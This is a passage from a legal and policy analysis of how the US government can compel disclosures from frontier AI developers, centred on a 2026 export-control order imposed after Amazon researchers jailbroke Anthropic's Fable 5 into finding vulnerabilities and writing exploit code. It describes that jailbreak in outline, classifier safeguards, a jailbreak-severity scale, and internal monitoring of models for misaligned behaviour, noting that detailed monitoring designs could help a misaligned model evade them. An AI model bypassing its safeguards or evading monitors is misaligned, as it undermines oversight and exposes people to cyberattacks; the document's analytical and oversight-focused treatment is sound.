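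But this power works only on companies that want to sell to the government, and only until officials use it. After excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon had no contract through which to ask the company for anything. Other agencies still wanted to know what Mythos Preview could do, and their chief information officers attended Anthropic's briefings in May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The agencies depended on the company's goodwill for that information.

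### Compelled speech

The First Amendment could limit any of these powers, because it restricts the government's ability to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts are most lenient when the government requires disclosure of facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, in that case preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. For other disclosure requirements, the government usually has to show a much closer fit between the rule and an important purpose.

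Capability disclosures can include both facts and opinions. A report that a model completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts is factual, but an assessment of whether the model poses a catastrophic risk is partly opinion, and experts disagree about it. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish such an assessment forces it to take a side in a public debate about its own product.

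In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The attorney general was to publish the reports. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state views on contested subjects, not merely describe a product for sale. Safety frameworks under SB 53 differ because they concern technical risks and a company's own procedures, but a summary of "catastrophic risk" is closer to the reports at issue in *X Corp.*

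Confidentiality helps the government's case but does not guarantee a win. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the same court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their products might harm children, even though the state would have kept the reports secret. The businesses would still have had to form opinions and record them for the government. A subpoena for existing documents is much safer, since the company wrote them for its own reasons. The First Amendment therefore limits compelled public disclosure most, newly written confidential assessments somewhat less, and demands for existing test results hardly at all.

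In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and took trade secrets. A federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026. Because the case concerns training data rather than model capabilities, it offers only indirect guidance on SB 53.

The Trump administration's December 2025 order told officials to look for state laws whose disclosure rules breach the First Amendment. If a court accepted a First Amendment argument against a state disclosure rule, developers could use the same argument against a federal one, because the amendment limits both state and federal governments.

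### Trade secrets and freedom of information

The Constitution also forbids the government to take property without paying for it, and trade secrets can be property. The main case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about safety data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law protected data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted under the later rules, because it knew the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell its product.

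Congress can therefore avoid the problem fairly simply by announcing the rules before companies submit anything. However, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute about raisins, the Court limited this reasoning. It treated permission to sell a dangerous pesticide as a benefit that the government could attach conditions to, but ordinary farming and selling as something people may do anyway. Developers would argue that selling a model is ordinary commerce, like selling raisins, while the government would compare it to selling a pesticide. The pesticide comparison seems closer for a model that can write exploits, at least if the developer wants to release it. It is weaker for a model that never leaves the company, because the developer gets no permission to sell in exchange for disclosure.

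Trade secret law restricts publication far more than confidential reporting, because a secret keeps most of its value if only a few officials know it but loses nearly all of it on publication. The type of information also matters, since a test score would rarely help a rival build a competing model, whereas training methods might. Even when disclosure amounts to a taking, the usual remedy is payment, so a company might not be able to prevent the disclosure.

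The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, so it could make a confidential report public. But it exempts classified information, confidential commercial information and records that other statutes protect. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most unpublished capability tests would qualify if officials made that promise. A separate criminal law forbids federal employees from leaking trade secrets.

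These exemptions limit what the public can find out, not what the government may demand. Protect Democracy learned this when the White House withheld all 30 records about its testing framework. The exemptions do not fully protect companies, either. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warned in June that it was unclear which liability, privilege and freedom of information protections would cover material shared under Executive Order 14409. One law that might have helped, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, had already lapsed once and was in force only until 30 September 2026. An exemption also does not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy of a report in a lawsuit.

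### Rulings and statutes that would settle the question

The full D.C. Circuit could decide whether a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is a supply chain risk. If the court required evidence of hostile intent, agencies could still decline to buy from a company that would not disclose its test results, but they would find it harder to label the company a security threat and bar their contractors from using it. If the court left the panel's ruling in place, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

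A ruling on the Defense Production Act is less likely to come soon, because somebody would first have to revive the reporting duty and a developer would have to resist it. Congress could avoid the wait when it next renews the act by stating that Section 705 covers capability tests of frontier models and raising the penalty for refusing. That would be a much smaller step than any of the three frontier bills, but it would give officials information without any power to act on it.

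The most useful ruling on compelled speech would come from a challenge to SB 53 itself. If a court upheld the law's required risk summaries as factual statements about a product, Congress could copy the requirement with some confidence. If the court struck it down, a similar federal statute would face the same First Amendment objection. Congress could still lower the legal risk by requiring developers to submit test results and incident logs confidentially, without requiring their opinions about how dangerous a model is.

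## The June 2026 export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could use its two newest models without a licence, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. The controls lasted 18 days. Officials never published the evidence for them, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

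### The release on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a prompt that got past them would usually unlock only low-risk behaviour. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

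The US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said at launch that probably no model could resist all narrower jailbreaks, and it kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether officials approved the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government about the release several times and nobody objected. Anthropic later said it had explicit approval. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials complained the company had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export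 controls on latest AI models* reports that the government had made clear this release would be the order's first test case. But Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch, and officials had not yet written a procedure for Anthropic to follow.

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already strained. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign telecommunications company had received access to Mythos. The White House said the telecommunications company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing a threat.

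### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had its researchers test Fable. They found a way to prompt the model that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to raise his concerns. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

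Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The order was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise need one. These letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's demand for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened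 criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

"Foreign person" here includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they live in the United States. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Paris did. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had left it no time to build one. It disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, whom he had not ordered it to cut off.

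The UK's AISI was testing the models at the time and lost access too, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### The government's account

David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei replied that the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with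 us".

Officials may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials did not raise this in their talks about the jailbreak. If officials took the suspicion seriously, it would help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable, even though the reported jailbreak involved only Fable's safeguards.

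Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said BIS did not need their sign-off for an is-informed letter.

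Kessler's testimony named CAISI as the body that assesses models but, in S&P Global's account, described none of its findings. The only reported CAISI conclusion on Fable comes from Anthropic, which said that the center's researchers tested both the original and replacement safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in reporting this, and did not say whether CAISI reached its view before or after the order. Officials could also have accepted that the safeguards were strong but considered them inadequate for a model this capable.

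### Anthropic's account and its tests

Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included only the request to withdraw Fable, with no details, and that senior staff took part in the talks from the start.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also warned that recalling a widely used model over a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

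Anthropic tested this claim over the next two weeks by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. On 30 June it reported that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight models it tried, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, also reproduced the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

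If these results are right, anyone who wanted the output in Amazon's report could have got it elsewhere. They reveal less about how far the technique could go. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, reviewed the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used publicly catalogued flaws and code with mistakes they had planted (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). A test with easy targets cannot show whether the same prompts would have worked on hard ones, where Fable's advantage over Haiku would matter.

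A better experiment would have compared Mythos 5, jailbroken Fable and a weaker model on difficult flaws that none of them had seen. Officials would have been right to worry if jailbroken Fable had performed like Mythos 5, while Anthropic would have been right that its safety margin had held if it had performed like the weaker model. Anthropic says that the technique unlocked no abilities unique to Mythos, but Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Neither side has published results that would show which account is correct.

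Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, because the prompts resembled questions that defenders normally ask. CyberScoop reported that other security and AI experts also saw no proof that anyone had reached the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

Officials had some reason not to rely on the clean record from testing, though, because a safeguard that has held so far can fail when attackers improve. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that an Anthropic defence had withstood about 198,000 attempts by January without a universal jailbreak, but that AISI had developed a new method of attack on closed models the following month.

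Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the new safeguards separately. The 99% figure covers only this technique, not jailbreaks in general. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic monitors for repeated attempts, and it says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

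The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Defenders are among those affected, because they also make the requests it blocks.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including federal agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and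 left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On the same day, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The sequence of these steps is odd if the jailbreak was the only concern, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 for a jailbreak to get past. A list of approved users, however, controls who has the model regardless of its safeguards, and would also address the reported fears about Chinese access.

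On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

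Nobody has explained publicly which change satisfied the government. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported after the first step that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to resolve the concerns. The new classifier is the only technical change Anthropic has described. Another developer facing a similar order would not know whether improving its classifier would be enough or whether it would also have to promise closer cooperation.

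### Two legal grounds

Lutnick based the order on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

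Section 4817 expressly allows interim controls by letter, which helps the government. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process set out earlier in the section, so Kessler's testimony that the order had no interagency review could hurt the government in court. The government might answer that agencies had already identified advanced AI as a sensitive technology, and that only the letter lacked that review.

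Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick restricted every foreign person in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown thought that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government could argue that a Chinese agency can pose as a customer in any country. On that reasoning, however, officials could restrict almost any useful product everywhere, and the regulation's list of countries would have little purpose.

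### Whether a model is a controlled item

Both provisions depend on export law covering the model. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. Mayer Brown pointed out that Lutnick did not identify any item that someone would need Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

Lawyers distinguish three things officials might want to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights (the trained parameters) the clearest fit for export law. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule. Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers and never gives them to customers, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them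 directly, but not ordinary users.

A model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. That user gets something export law is meant to protect without obtaining the weights. But this theory supports controls on particular answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the factual point in dispute.

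### Whether remote use is an export

The hardest question for the government is whether a person who sends a prompt to an American server and reads the reply has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June.

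To apply the order to foreigners inside the United States, the government needs the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to Fable is such a release. Under a 2016 BIS rule, a release must actually reveal the technology, so theoretical or potential access does not count. Fable's users see its replies but never its weights, architecture or source code.

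Commerce could respond that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude. But the essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If laborious extraction does not make object code a deemed export, distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as one.

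The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be quicker than recovering source code, and an inexact copy can still be dangerous. But these differences are a better argument for changing the rule than for reinterpreting it without notice.

Congress was already considering such a change. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, but the bill had not become law when Lutnick acted. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein took the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power. It is only moderate evidence, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency arguably already has. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they record BIS's own view.

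Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations do not cover software that its maker has published widely, and Fable was available to the general public. The government would reply that Anthropic had sold access under its own terms without publishing the model itself. That reply is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that selling access released the model's technology.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter made the government's case look weaker because it showed that Lutnick had used a provision about particular countries to impose a worldwide restriction, and had targeted the models instead of specific answers. The order might have been upheld for foreign employees with access to the weights, but its legal basis was much weaker for ordinary customers, who accounted for nearly all of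 its effect.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On 23 June one of those customers, Legion LegalTech, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product around Fable. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic did not join the case.

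Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would have been hard to win, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from review under that Act. Legion would probably have had to show that BIS had no power to issue the order or that the order was unconstitutional.

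Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on the government's legal theory. The government could use the theory again and withdraw the next order before a court rules, since a developer losing sales every day has good reason to settle quickly.

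### Anthropic's four commitments

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments:

1. **Early access.** It will give government testers expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, before broad release.
2. **Faster warnings.** It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 created.
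3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first commitment goes beyond the executive order in one respect, because the order provides for testing a model's capabilities but does not mention its safeguards. The Fable dispute was mostly about safeguards, so testing them would give officials more relevant evidence in a similar dispute. But Anthropic promised access before "broad release", while the order provides for access up to 30 days before trusted partners receive a model. Officials could therefore get a model later under Anthropic's wording than under the order.

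Anthropic also left itself room to interpret the promises. It did not say how early it would provide access, or who would decide whether an advance was material or a jailbreak significant. The public gets no new information about test results under any of the commitments.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Amazon and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale with four criteria.

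| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or common tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

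Anthropic illustrates the first criterion, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have scored very high, because attackers would have learned of a dangerous flaw that nobody could yet patch. The same behaviour today would score nothing on this criterion, because ordinary scanners and existing models can also find the flaw, as IT Brief explains.

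Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would also score low for capability gain, because eight weaker models could write the same exploit. Its score for breadth is less certain, because the published accounts do not show how many other tasks the technique would unlock. Amazon's researchers could provide that evidence by testing it on a wider range of problems.

The Log4Shell example also shows that the same jailbreak scores lower on the scale as publicly available models improve, even though the damage an attacker could do with it has not fallen. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawal achieves little if attackers can use another, but it would be a poor guide to the total danger from all the models on the market.

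Another gap in the draft is that it mainly ranks jailbreaks. Anthropic would start emergency measures immediately for the worst class, such as a jailbreak being used to cripple a power grid, but neither the company nor the government has said what score would justify a shutdown order. Developers would also do much of the scoring, at least at first, and a developer whose product is at risk has a reason to give low scores.

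### Acting without an agreed threshold

The two sides judged risk by different standards, so much of the June dispute would have remained even if they had agreed on the facts. Anthropic compared jailbroken Fable with what attackers could already get from other models and saw little added risk. One official told Axios that no other model passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration until the government's defences were stronger. By that standard, the main problem was the underlying model's power, and any bypass was alarming. Both standards are defensible, but no published rule specified which one applied.

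The official's standard also fits badly with the timing. If any model as capable as Mythos needed clearance, officials had a reason to stop Fable before 9 June. They knew it was coming and had helped test its safeguards, but they acted three days after the release, when stopping it was much more disruptive for users.

Supporters of the order can point to its results. Within three weeks Anthropic had blocked the technique, promised officials earlier access and started work on a common scale. The company says it would have cooperated anyway, but no one can check this. Even if pressure was necessary, the order was broader than it had to be. The letter of 26 June shows that Lutnick could exempt vetted American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. If he had done so on 12 June, those organisations could have kept Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign researchers could have used the models while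 they worked on the fix.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials use such blunt tools because they have no trusted process for evaluating security risks and no proportionate remedies. Officials could, for example, have given Anthropic a deadline to fix the jailbreak, or required it to block all cybersecurity requests to Fable in the meantime. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS publish a temporary export classification with technical parameters, so that every developer would know what level of capability concerned the government. That would help clarify the threshold but would not settle whether BIS may regulate remote access. Congress could settle that question by passing the pending bill.

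At the July hearing, members of both parties questioned how BIS was using its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the pathway in the June executive order.

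The order may also make companies less willing to report the flaws they find. Amazon's researchers did useful work, but a company that discovers a jailbreak now knows that telling officials could get a partner's product, or its own, pulled from the market within a day. A rival could exploit this by reporting a minor flaw as a major one. Anthropic has since opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement, and they are free to warn other developers. But the channel pays them nothing and does not cover jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

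## What developers would have to disclose, to whom and when

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards in June, no rule told them whom to inform, what to include or how quickly to do it. Similarly few rules cover what developers learn about their own models. A disclosure rule would have to specify which companies and models it covers, what those companies must report, to whom and by when, and how anyone will check the reports.

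### Which models and companies to cover

Lawmakers have mostly used three triggers: the computing power used to train a model, the model's measured capability, and the size of the company. California and New York combine computing power with revenue, while Executive Order 14409 relies on a capability test.

Training compute is the easiest threshold to apply, since a developer knows the figure before training starts. But a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model only just passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train an equally capable one a year later with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations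 at the slow end of that range, or fewer than 2 × 10²⁴ at the fast end. Neither of these later models would count as a frontier model under SB 53. A model can also become more capable after training if the developer lets it work longer on each problem, which a training threshold does not measure.

Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but the rule would then cover more of the small companies that David Sacks worries about. Covering a company by mistake matters less under a disclosure rule, which only requires it to file a report, than under the rules Barnett had in mind, which would ban training above the threshold.

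A capability trigger is closer to what officials care about, since a model that is good at hacking counts however cheaply it was trained. But someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and the developer usually tests it first, so a developer that tests less thoroughly will find less to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the same problem with risk assessments: if a company must report only when it does an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for one, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

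Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group behind September's coalition letter, prefers rules that cover companies rather than individual models. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) points out that a frontier system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the computing power available to it and its scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). A developer can make a system much more capable by improving its scaffolding, without training a new model, so a rule that applies only to new models would miss the change.

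Revenue is a poor way to decide which companies to cover, though. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up worth $32 billion at last report, whose website had about 320 words on it. Such a company could build a frontier model before it had much revenue, and would then escape most of California's duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used both development spending and revenue to define its largest developers, according to BillTrack50. That would help only if high spending alone were enough to qualify a developer.

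No single trigger is reliable, but a law could use computing power or spending, which are easy to measure, to decide which developers must test their models, and then use the test results to decide how much those developers must report.

### What to report about internal use

SB 53 largely lets developers decide what to include in their reports on internal use, and a California Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for its disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap with specific questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

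Their list covers any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as doing AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Most earlier writers counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. The broader definition seems better, because a model sold to the public can still do serious damage if the developer also lets it rewrite the code that trains its successor.

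**Capabilities.** Developers would report their internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks for programming and AI research, how those models' abilities differ from those of the models on sale, and what share of the computing power used to run models internally goes to the internal ones. Outsiders could then see how fast a company was improving and spot a sudden jump in a dangerous field. Competitors could also learn about a company's research plans from the figures, and might speed up their own research if they saw it shift computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing relative figures instead of raw ones. Anthropic has already published something similar, reporting that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

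**Usage.** A regulator would want to know which tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers show where an accident could do the most harm. For example, a model that writes training data could pass its faults on to the next model. Companies may object that the answers reveal how they work. They may also fear criticism, since they might have to admit that nobody reviews most of the changes, and redaction would not make that acceptable to a regulator.

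**Safety mitigations.** The developer would describe how it monitors its models, how hard it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour. Outsiders can find weaknesses that the company missed. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitoring system helps an intruder or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that companies can describe alignment training quite freely, because doing so exposes few specific weaknesses, but should share the design of individual safeguards only in confidence.

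The last group of questions, on governance, covers which uses are forbidden, who has access, what the company does when a model misbehaves, and how often it reviews its rules. Anthropic, for instance, has disclosed that it tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use the model widely. Knowing who has access also helps outsiders judge the risk that insiders will misuse a powerful model. But a company that expects to publish its findings may investigate itself less thoroughly, and companies may cite competitors' weaker rules to justify not improving their own.

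If a company cannot answer everything, the paper prioritises four items: the behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses, how its internal models differ from its public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that experts review. A company could answer the first three vaguely, but the last is a number, so it is harder to evade and easier to compare across companies and over time.

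### Disclosing how AI builds new AI

Several of those questions concern AI that does AI research. A company whose models do most of that work could improve them quickly without hiring anyone or releasing a product, and outsiders would see little sign of it. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models.

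*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers file a report on research automation every quarter, and another whenever something material changed. The government would keep the filings confidential and publish a combined report once a year. If it had cause for concern, it could send an accredited private verifier to examine the company.

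The annual report is the weakest part. The country has only about five frontier developers, so officials would struggle to publish useful averages without revealing much about each company, and figures up to a year old would be badly out of date. The think tank IFP recommends that companies also publicly share trends in research automation, which would give outsiders more current information, but public figures are the most likely to set off a race.

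The European Union already requires some of this disclosure from developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they can do to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write a model report for the EU's AI Office. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the report must describe the developer's past and expected use of the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The code also requires information about governance. Like SB 53, it does not specify which facts about internal use a company must give, so one signatory could write a paragraph and another ten pages. The report is also tied to putting a model on the European market, so a model kept for the company's own research may never have one.

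### Who should see exact results

A developer might find that its new model can break into one brand of industrial controller in nine attempts out of ten. The controller's maker, the utilities that use it and a regulator deciding whether the model is safe to release would all need that detail. Publishing it, however, would show attackers which target to try first and rival developers what is achievable. If the developer published only that the model has "advanced cyber capabilities", attackers and rivals would learn little, but the maker and the utilities would not know what to fix.

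Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a summary, regulators get the full results in confidence, and a few cleared testers get the model itself and the details of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would send the sensitive material through the secure channels that financial and other auditors already use. They would also let companies delay some public disclosures. For instance, a company could tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to and tell the public a little later.

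Some evidence suggests that restricted disclosure still produces useful scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK's AISI versions of their classifiers that the public could not see. Government testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

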